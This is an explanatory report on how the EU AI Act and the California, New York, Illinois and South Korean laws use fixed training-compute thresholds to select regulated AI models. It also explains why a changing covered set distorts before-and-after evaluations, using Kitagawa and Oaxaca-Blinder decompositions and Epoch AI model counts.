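# Fixed compute thresholds and the changing set of regulated AI models

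## How laws use training compute to choose which AI models to regulate

Several jurisdictions, including the European Union, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea, place extra duties on companies that develop the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. All five identify these models by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the duties apply. Legislators set the thresholds as fixed numbers, but developers use more computation every year, so the set of models above each threshold keeps changing. Any evaluation of what such a law has achieved has to account for this change.

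The models in question are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a network, the developer feeds it text, images or sound cut into small units called tokens (in text, a word or a piece of one). After each batch, a computer adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts the material better. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. One addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Chip makers use a similar abbreviation, FLOP/s, for speed in operations per second, but the laws count the total.

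The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain why a regulator would choose training compute as a measure. It combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data into one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers also know the figure early, because they have to allocate chips before a large run begins. The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says it may change its approach.

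### Working out the number

For a standard language model the estimate takes one line:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where C is the training compute in operations, P is the number of active parameters (those used to process each token) and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter per token. Processing a token takes two, because the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum. The backward pass through the network, which works out the corrections to the parameters, takes about four more. In a "dense" model, every parameter is active for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, so only the parameters in those parts count towards P.

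Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a dense model, and Meta published both inputs: 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

A model trained with almost 4 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well below the 10^26 used by American states and South Korea, so one law can cover it while another does not.

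The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the average share of that peak they achieved. Its guidelines give the example of an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train on processors with a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second. At an average of half that peak, training used about 10^23 FLOP.

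For the EU threshold, the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the main training run (pre-training), later fine-tuning on narrower material, and the generation of synthetic training data, including discarded samples. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. The total excludes compute used for safety testing, failed experiments, and generating synthetic data that anyone can download. It also excludes the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. A distilled model can therefore come close to its parent's abilities with a much smaller compute total.

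The Commission asks for compute estimates accurate to within 30%, so a company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have a model that took 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

### Article 51 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their products, in two tiers. The Commission's rough test for the lower tier is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The upper tier covers models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights that are specific to the most capable models. Providers (the companies that put the models on the market) must evaluate these upper-tier models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure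 the models against cyberattack. They also lose exemptions that the Act otherwise grants to open-source releases.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act places a general-purpose model in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Measuring these capabilities directly would require agreed tests, which the Act leaves to the Commission to specify. In the meantime, the Act presumes that any general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

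The European Commission states that it does not read "high-impact" as a fixed level of capability, and it expects that level to rise as the best models improve. The compute threshold, however, stays at 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could be among the most advanced in one year and far behind a few years later, and it would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities both times.

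A provider whose model meets the threshold, or will meet it, must notify the Commission within two weeks. Providers often have to do this before training ends, because the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main run starts. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes the method.

The provider can use the same notification to contest the presumption, but it bears the burden of proving that, exceptionally, its model does not present systemic risks. The most direct argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, supported by benchmark results or forecasts. The Commission weighs this evidence along with how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because it considers such a model to still pose systemic risks and treats the safeguards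 as part of the provider's compliance. The provider's duties continue unless and until the Commission accepts its arguments, and it must notify the Commission again if the facts later change substantially. A provider's case should get stronger as newer models surpass its own, but it still has to make that case separately for each model.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent under criteria in an annex to the Act. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. After six months, the provider can request a reassessment if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider.

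Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts (secondary legislation under a power that the Act grants) to amend the thresholds when necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. It lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. But the Commission judges what is necessary, and proposals to raise the compute threshold have not yet changed it. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25. That edition flags every passage altered by the Digital Omnibus, a recent package of amendments, and it flags none in this article.

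Coverage depends on dates as well as FLOP. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, followed on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Llama 3.1 405B is in this older group, so a researcher who set its compliance deadline at August 2025 because of its 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would be two years early.

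### When a modified model counts as a new one

After a model's main training run, developers usually fine-tune it and release updated versions, and other companies adapt it for their own purposes. The Commission's guidelines treat these cases differently depending on who does the work. If the original provider keeps developing the model, or has someone do so on its behalf, all versions from the same large pre-training run count as one model, with one lifecycle and continuing duties, even if they are released under different names.

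A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the Act presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

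If a company cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, it instead uses a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP where the original model carries systemic risk. This fallback is stricter for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to adapt Llama 3.1 405B would not become a provider if it relied on Meta's published numbers, but a company that used the same amount to adapt an equally large model with undisclosed training compute might. The Commission thinks few modifications reach a third at present and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

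### The other laws

California was the first American state to use training compute to choose which AI models to regulate. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The statute defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (a form of training by reward).

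A developer's duties also depend on its revenue. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Only a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer whose revenue grows from $450 million to $550 million takes on these additional duties the next year, even if its models have not changed.

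New York and Illinois copied this design closely. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two cutoffs and applies from 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also has them and requires yearly audits by independent third parties. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement begins a year later.

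None of the three state laws has an equivalent of the EU's one-third rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers under New York's law.

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the cutoff at a cumulative 10^26 FLOP or more. Operators of such systems may have to run a risk management plan and protect users throughout the system's life. Compute alone may not be enough to bring a system under these rules, because the draft decree also required it to meet criteria that the government sets by public notice (Chambers, *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement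 Decree of the AI Framework Act*). The government later said that it would finalise the decree largely as drafted (MLex, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

| Law | Compute cutoff | Revenue or other test | Start date | What triggers the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | No revenue test; the Commission can designate models below the line | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | The model; its provider carries the duties |
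| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties | 1 January 2026 | The model for transparency reports; the developer's size for the framework |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | 1 January 2027 | Same as California |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Same as California, with audits for large developers |
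| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP | Further criteria by public notice, in the draft decree | 22 January 2026 | The AI system; its operator carries the duties |

All of these duties legally fall on a company or a person, but the laws differ in what they classify. The EU classifies only the model, so the model is the natural unit for a researcher to count. The American state laws also classify the company, so a company can move between light and heavy duties while its list of frontier models stays the same.

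Federal policy used the 10^26 threshold before state laws did. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A week earlier, the Commerce Department had issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls that used 10^26 operations to decide which closed models' weights (their trained parameters) needed a licence to leave the country. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, before companies had to comply. Neither rule was in force long enough to produce much of a compliance record, but the state laws kept the number and the phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

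### How a covered set changes

The covered set is all the models that a threshold brings under a law at a given date. Models usually enter it when developers train them past the threshold, but a model can also cross after release, because further training adds to its total compute. For this reason, the Commission expects providers to keep tracking compute throughout a model's life. In the EU, designation can also bring in a model that never crosses the threshold.

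A model leaves the covered set when its provider retires it. It also leaves the EU's set if its provider successfully challenges the presumption, though it may stay on sale. Nothing in the EU or state laws removes a model because newer ones have overtaken it.

Amending a law's definition also changes which models it regulates, and the laws give different bodies a role in this. The European Commission can change the EU threshold directly. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York will publish recommended updates in annual reports from 2028, and Illinois will do the same from 2029.

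New York amended its law before the law took effect. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the version enacted in 2025 as covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them at a cost above $5 million. A company counted as a large developer if it had trained at least one such model and spent more than $100 million on compute in total. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. The amended text also has no clause on distillation. A model distilled from a frontier model for $6 million would have counted as a frontier model under the first version, but under the amended version it will count only if its own training passes 10^26 operations.

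## How a changing set of models distorts a before-and-after comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the EU AI Act has led developers to have outside experts test their models more often. The simplest method is a before-and-after comparison. She lists every model above 10^25 FLOP at a date before the Act's duties began, calculates the share that had external tests, and does the same for a later date. If the share rose from 60% to 75%, the 15-point increase would look like the effect of the Act.

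The subtraction treats the two lists as the same models at two dates, but most of the models on the second list may not have existed at the first date. The mix of developers can also change. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) put the frontier, the most compute-intensive models of the day, at 10^25 to 10^26 operations, so the EU threshold started at the lower edge of the frontier. As the largest training runs grow, the same threshold takes in models further behind the leaders, from companies that could not have afforded such a run a few years earlier. If those companies use external testers less than the leaders do, the average falls even though no company has cut back on testing. The part of a change in an average that comes from a change in who is being averaged is called a composition effect. The rest is the within-group change, which comes from the same kinds of members behaving differently.

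Composition effects can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. In the spring of 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic shut much of the American economy, pay seemed to be rising fast. *The Illusion of Wage Growth* (Crust, Daly and Hobijn, 2020) reports that median weekly earnings of full-time workers rose by 10.4% in the year to the second quarter. Many low-wage workers had lost their jobs and so dropped out of the data. Among people who had worked full-time throughout the year, earnings growth was almost 8 percentage points lower and had slowed since the end of 2019. The paper gives the example of a restaurant owner who pays herself $75,000 and two servers $27,000 each, an average of $43,000. If she lays off both servers, average pay at the restaurant rises to $75,000 without anyone getting a raise.

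They also warned that the error would reverse in the recovery, when returning low-wage workers pulled the average down. A compute threshold that stays fixed while training runs grow resembles the recovery, because new models keep entering the regulated group.

### Splitting the change into two parts

The standard way to separate the two components comes from Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, who published it in 1955. Demographers wanted to know how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from differences in their age, sex and race make-up. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, restate her formula for two populations, and it works equally well for one covered set at two dates. In year 1 and year 3:

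Change in the average = Σ [(s₁ + s₃)/2 × (r₃ − r₁)] + Σ [(r₁ + r₃)/2 × (s₃ − s₁)]

The researcher sorts the models into groups, such as models from leading developers and models from everyone else. For each group, s₁ and s₃ are its shares of all covered models in year 1 and year 3, and r₁ and r₃ are its rates in those years, here the proportion of its models that had external tests. Σ means that she calculates the bracket for every group and adds the results. The left-hand sum is the within-group change, which measures how far each group's rate moved, weighted by the group's average share. The right-hand sum is the composition effect, which measures how far each group's share moved, weighted by its average rate. The two sums add up exactly to the change in the overall average.

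The formula requires only shares and rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that researchers can therefore do the calculation without data on individuals, which helps where privacy is a concern. A regulator that holds confidential notifications could likewise publish a few group figures without naming any company.

### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, 20 models are above the threshold in year 1, before the law's duties begin. Ten come from leading developers and ten from other developers. External testing covered 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, so the overall rate is 60%. By year 3 the law is in force and covers 80 models. Leading developers have 20 of them, with 90% tested, and other developers have 60, with 50% tested. The overall rate is again 60%.

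| Group | Share, year 1 | Share, year 3 | Tested, year 1 | Tested, year 3 | Within-group change | Composition effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | 50% | 25% | 80% | 90% | +3.75 points | −21.25 points |
| Other developers | 50% | 75% | 40% | 50% | +6.25 points | +11.25 points |
| All covered models | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% | +10 points | −10 points |

Both groups improved by 10 points, but the average did not change. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the law had no effect. Only the total composition effect of −10 points is worth reporting, because one group's share can rise only if another's falls, and the figures for single groups therefore mean little on their own.

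If the mix had stayed half and half, as in year 1, but each group had tested at its year 3 rate, the average would have been 70%. If the mix had changed as it did but each group had kept testing at its year 1 rate, the average would have dropped to 50%.

If the set had grown from 20 to 80 models but stayed evenly split between the groups, the composition effect would have been zero. The effect occurs only when the groups' shares change and their rates differ.

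The fourfold growth is plausible. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that roughly 30 models above 10^25 FLOP were publicly available in April 2025 and gives a median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028. It warns, however, that these counts do not translate directly into the number of models covered by the Act.

### What the split can and cannot establish

The within-group change of 10 points is not necessarily the effect of the law. Developers might have done more testing anyway, because customers asked for it or because testing got cheaper. In *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010) explain that decompositions quantify the contribution of various factors in an accounting sense, and caution that the results do not generally have a causal interpretation. A decomposition removes one source of error from the comparison, but a researcher still needs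 some evidence of what would have happened without the law to attribute the remaining change to it.

The result also depends on the weights, although they make no difference in the example because both groups improved equally. If the other developers had instead improved by 20 points, to 60%, while the leaders still improved by 10, the overall average would have risen by 7.5 points, to 67.5%. With year 1 shares as weights, the within-group change is 15 points and the composition effect is −7.5. With year 3 shares, they are 17.5 and −10, and with Kitagawa's averaged weights, 16.25 and −8.75. Fortin and colleagues argue that the choice depends on which comparison is meaningful, and that no single answer is right. Year 1 shares suit a researcher interested in the mix of developers that the threshold originally selected, while year 3 shares suit one interested in the models that the law covers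 now.

The choice of groups matters more. In the original example, the "other developers" might consist of large technology companies, which have 60% of their models tested, and start-ups, which have 20% tested. In year 1 each kind has five models, so four of the ten, or 40%, are tested. In year 3 the large companies have 45 models and the start-ups 15, so 30 of the 60, or 50%, are tested. The 10-point improvement among "other developers" came entirely from large companies' growing share of the models, since neither kind of company changed its testing rate. Splitting the whole covered set into three groups instead of two reduces the within-group change from 10 points to 3.75, all of it from the leaders.

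No list of groups can rule this out completely. Fortin and colleagues state that the overall split is valid if, among members with the same recorded characteristics, the unrecorded characteristics have the same distribution in both populations. This is a strong assumption for AI models. A company that trains its first model above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 may differ from one that did so in 2024 in ways that no public database records, such as how many safety staff it employs.

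A researcher with several characteristics to account for would normally use regression. Two economists published this version independently in 1973. Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, estimated how much of the pay gap in American cities came from differences in workers' characteristics and how much from discrimination, and Alan Blinder used almost the same technique on wage gaps in the same year. Neither knew of Kitagawa's paper. The method fits a straight line to each year's data:

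r = a + b × X

Here r is the predicted testing rate, X is a characteristic of the model, a is the rate when X is zero, and b is how much the rate rises when X rises by one. The change in the average is then:

(a₃ − a₁) + X̄₃ × (b₃ − b₁) + b₁ × (X̄₃ − X̄₁)

The subscripts again mark the year, and X̄ is the average of X over the covered models in that year. The first two terms are the within-group change, and the last is the composition effect. In the example, let X be 1 for a model from a leading developer and 0 for any other. Then a rises from 0.4 to 0.5, b is 0.4 in both years, and X̄ falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The within-group change is 0.1 and the composition effect is 0.4 × (−0.25) = −0.1, as before. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of this one, for yes-or-no outcomes and categorical characteristics. Regression also accepts continuous characteristics, such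 as training compute or the developer's revenue. But with only 20 models in the first year, a researcher can include very few characteristics before the estimates become useless.

Some kinds of model may also have no earlier counterpart. If the first video generator above the threshold appears in year 3, there is no year 1 rate to compare it with. Labour economists have the same difficulty with jobs. Fortin and colleagues note that many of the information technology occupations of 2000 did not exist in 1980. They describe a method by Hugo Ñopo that calculates the usual two components only for the kinds of member present in both populations and reports the contribution of the unmatched kinds separately. If the covered set changes quickly, a comparison could be possible for only a minority of its models.

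### Totals and rates

A researcher can count models instead of averaging, but growth in the covered set then directly affects the counts. In the invented example, the number of covered models with external tests rose from 12 to 48, and the number without them rose from 8 to 32. Both figures quadrupled because the set quadrupled. A supporter of the law could quote the first increase, and an opponent could quote the second.

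The difference between a total and a rate is clearer with incidents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that covered models caused four serious incidents in year 1, when there were 20 of them, and eight in year 3, when there were 80. The total doubled, but the rate halved from 0.2 incidents per model to 0.1.

The total is the right figure for judging how much harm covered models cause or how many investigators a regulator needs to hire, while the rate is the right figure for judging how likely a typical covered model is to cause an incident. The same arithmetic as before explains the change in the total. The set grew by 60 models, which at the average rate of 0.15 incidents per model would have added nine incidents. The rate fell by 0.1, which across the average of 50 models removed five, leaving a net increase of four.

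Neither figure measures the effect of the law, and the rate also depends on which models are in the set. Suppose that leading developers' models caused all the incidents in both years, perhaps because far more people use them. In year 1, ten such models caused four incidents, or 0.4 each. In year 3, 20 of them caused eight, again 0.4 each. The overall rate halved without any model becoming safer, because 50 more models joined the set from developers whose products caused no incidents. If heavier use explains why leading developers' models cause more incidents, incidents per user or per million queries would be a better rate, but researchers can calculate that only if developers disclose usage.

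### Following the same models over time

Crust and colleagues followed workers who had kept full-time jobs all year and found that their wage growth had slowed. The official employment cost index, which tracks pay for a fixed set of jobs, showed a similar slowdown. A researcher studying AI models could likewise compare the two dates using only models that were on the market at both.

Comparing only those present in both periods works for workers because most of them stay. In normal times, according to Crust and colleagues, about 7% of Americans with full-time jobs become unemployed or leave the labour force in a year. AI developers replace their models much faster. If only four of the 20 models from year 1 are still on sale in year 3, a change in one of them moves the result by 25 percentage points. The four are also unlikely to be typical, because developers keep old models available for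 particular reasons, such as business customers having built products on them.

Some outcomes cannot change in a comparison limited to models that were on sale both before and after the duties took effect. A model released without external testing in year 1 still lacks external pre-release testing in year 3, whatever the law requires of newer models. The EU also gives older models a two-year grace period, so until that period ends, the comparison would mostly measure the effect of duties that did not yet apply to these models.

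Under the Commission's guidelines, successive versions can count as one model, so a model on both the before and after lists may be quite different software by the second date.

Price statisticians have long faced the same problem with computers, which manufacturers replace with better ones every year or so. *An Application of the Oaxaca-Blinder Decomposition to the Price Deflation Problem* (Aizcorbe and de Haan, 2024) uses the 1973 Oaxaca-Blinder method to split the change in average prices into inflation and quality change, without requiring the same products to be on sale throughout. Researchers studying AI laws can often follow developers instead of models, since a company usually outlasts its products, but companies that first cross the threshold after the law starts have no earlier covered models to compare.

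Adding a comparison group does not necessarily solve the problem. Many evaluations of laws use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among units outside the law from the change among units inside it. When the units differ between periods, the usual versions assume that the make-up of both groups stays the same. Sant'Anna and Xu (2023), in *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes*, illustrate the problem with an earlier study that used surveys from 1996 to 2002 to estimate how Napster, the file-sharing service, affected music sales. Early internet users tended to be younger, richer and better educated than later ones. As the internet spread, its users came to include more households that would not have spent much on music anyway, so a researcher who ignored this change would attribute too much of the fall in spending to Napster.

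Sant'Anna and Xu also derive a test that compares an estimate that allows for changing composition with one that assumes composition stays the same. They applied it to a study of a 2008 tariff cut between South Africa and Mozambique, found no significant sign of a problem, and got results similar to the original ones. So a changing population does not always distort a study's results. With a few dozen AI models, however, such a test would have little power, so finding no problem would be only weak evidence that there isn't one.

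### When the law changes who is covered

So far, the set of covered models has changed for reasons unrelated to the law, such as cheaper chips. But a threshold gives developers a reason to stay below it. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could stop at 9 × 10^24, or distil a smaller model from a larger one, because the EU does not count the larger model's training compute toward the smaller one's total. It could also keep a model off the European market.

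Of the 80 covered models in year 3, 48 had external tests and 32 did not. If the law had not persuaded any developer to do more testing, but the developers of 20 untested models had trained them slightly less and so kept them below the threshold, the covered set would have 60 models, 48 of them tested. The testing rate would be 80%, which looks like a large success compared with 60% in year 1, but the 20 untested models would still exist and their developers would have none of the duties. If the developers of 20 tested models had kept them below the threshold instead, perhaps because careful small companies found the paperwork too expensive, the rate would have been 28 out of 60, or 47%, and the law would have appeared to reduce testing.

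The Kitagawa split does not solve this problem. Fortin and colleagues explain that when a treatment changes the characteristics a researcher holds constant, the resulting estimate is only a partial effect, because it leaves out whatever the treatment does by changing those characteristics. Here, the law caused part of the composition effect. Subtracting the composition effect would therefore omit part of what the law did, while leaving it in would count avoidance as better testing.

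Including models somewhat below the threshold in the comparison can reveal avoidance. In the example, testing among all 80 models is still 60%, so the rise to 80% disappears. Economists also look for bunching, an excess of firms or models just under a threshold. Whether avoidance counts as a failure depends on what legislators wanted. A developer that trains a much smaller and less dangerous model because of the law has arguably done what they hoped, but one that stops training at 9 × 10^24 operations has changed very little except the model's legal status.

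The European Commission can also add models to the regulated set by designating ones below the threshold, and it would presumably pick those that worry it most. If those models had less external testing than the average covered model, each designation would lower the average amount of testing, and a regulator that used this power would look worse than one that did not.

The law may also affect models that it doesn't cover. Fortin and colleagues recall the old point that abolishing trade unions would change non-union wages too, so today's non-union wages do not show what everyone would earn without unions. Similarly, if demand from covered developers creates a market in external testing, uncovered developers may start buying it, and the gap in testing between the two groups would understate the law's effect. If covered developers instead book up all the good testers, uncovered developers may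 do less testing, and the gap would overstate the effect.

### When the distortion flatters a law and when it hides a benefit

With two groups, the composition effect equals the rise in the newcomers' share times the difference between the newcomers' and leaders' average rates over the two years. In the invented example, this is 0.25 × (0.45 − 0.85) = −0.10. The sign depends on whether the group whose share is growing does better or worse on the chosen measure.

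A before-and-after comparison understates a law's benefit when the growing group of newcomers does worse than the rest. Newcomers plausibly do worse on external testing, published safety frameworks and security against theft, which leading developers can more easily afford. The comparison overstates the benefit when newcomers do better. Incidents per model may fall simply because newcomers have fewer users, and average scores on tests of dangerous capabilities may fall relative to the best models because newcomers are further behind them. The comparison also overstates the benefit when the least careful developers avoid the law by staying below the threshold.

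An amendment can also suddenly distort the comparison. If legislators raised the threshold in year 3 so that only the 20 models from leading developers remained covered, the testing rate would rise from 60% to 90% on the day the amendment took effect, because the other 60 models would no longer be counted.

A change in the mix of covered models can also make one measure look worse and another look better. Suppose that developers' behaviour had not changed between year 1 and year 3, and only the mix had shifted. External testing would have fallen from 60% to 50%, while incidents per model would have halved. A researcher who ignored the shift might conclude that developers had become less careful and their models safer, and perhaps even that external testing did not matter much for safety.

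## How many models are above the thresholds now

The main public count comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of AI models and estimates their training compute. Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The list ends in mid-2025, so it gives only a rough minimum for October 2026.

### From GPT-4 to Grok 4

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. More than a year later, the two largest training runs Epoch had estimated were those of Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25. Developers announced about two models above 10^25 FLOP per month in 2024, and Epoch had identified more than 30 by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028.

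The 33 models come from 12 developers. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five, for a total of 19. The other 14 come from Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu, Nvidia, Huawei, ByteDance and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

Far fewer models have reached 10^26, the cutoff in the American state laws and in South Korea. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies the first as Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025 and Epoch estimates at 4.6 × 10^26. The only other model on the list with an estimate above 10^26 is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate, and some of them may also be above 10^26.

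The largest published estimate is for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. Grok 4 is missing from the list of 33, so the list is out of date. In September 2026 Epoch AI still called it the largest known training run. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate the largest run would have grown more than tenfold since Grok-3. Growth may have slowed, but Epoch also notes that leading developers have been publishing fewer training details, so larger runs could well exist without a public estimate.

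### How Epoch finds the models

To compile the list, Epoch reviewed every recent release from seven companies it knew had enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It looked more briefly at other developers already in its database. It then searched test results and public leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest of three models known to be above 10^25, with a somewhat lower leaderboard bar for Chinese models. It also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This search is likely to find any language model that competes publicly for attention, but it cannot find one that a company trained and kept private.

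The wider database had 3,545 entries on 13 June 2026. Epoch marks some of them as "notable", and it bases its projections on those. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies if it meets any one of several criteria:

- researchers have cited it more than 5,000 times;
- it cost more than $1 million to train (in 2023 dollars), or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
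- it has more than a million monthly users;
- it had the best performance of its time on a recognised task;
- it has comparable historical importance, or Epoch's staff judge it equally notable.

The minimum number of citations for a notable model used to be 1,000, so counts of notable models from different editions of the database are not strictly comparable. The minimum training cost is 1% of the cost of the most expensive run, so it rises as that run gets more expensive. If the most expensive run costs $500 million, the minimum is $5 million. This makes little difference yet for models above 10^25 FLOP, because training one costs tens of millions of dollars, and the minimum will not exceed that until the most expensive run costs several billion.

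At lower thresholds, the notability filter excludes many models. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, the compute figure in the Commission's rough test for general-purpose models, but classed only 156 of them as notable. A study of the EU's lower tier that used only notable models would miss more than half of the models Epoch knew of.

Epoch aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. A count for the most recent quarter is therefore too low at first and rises as Epoch adds the missing models. In a before-and-after study, the "after" period should have ended at least several months before the data are collected.

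Epoch's projections count training runs, not products. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by training its earlier model V3 further, so Epoch counts the two as one, though neither is on its list of 33. This is close to the Commission's view that all versions a provider develops from one large pre-training run are a single model. Epoch may not apply this rule throughout its list, which has separate entries for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Epoch thinks o1 and o3 build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, all three would count as one under the rule used for DeepSeek.

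### Estimating compute from outside

A few developers publish their total training compute, and Epoch AI records it. For the others, the preferred method in Epoch's *Estimation* is to calculate the number of operations with the 6PD formula from the first section, then multiply by the number of passes through the data if there was more than one. This works only if the developer has disclosed the sizes of the model and its training data.

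The alternative is to start from hardware. OpenAI disclosed that it trained one version of ImageGPT, an early image model, for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, a chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. Real runs reach only part of the peak, because chips wait for memory and for one another. Assuming 30%, Epoch gets

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

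Large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of their chips' peak speed. At 50%, the same disclosure would give an estimate of 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP, two-thirds higher than at 30%. This assumption can decide whether a model is above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since a run estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% comes to 1.3 × 10^25 at 50%. Other missing details can matter more. In Epoch's example of MedBERT, a medical language model, not knowing which number format the chip used could change the estimate by a factor of four.

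When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch estimates its training compute from its test scores. For each test, Epoch plots the scores of models with known compute, fits a curve, and finds the amount of compute that would normally produce the model's score. It then takes the median of these estimates across tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are on the list because of such estimates.

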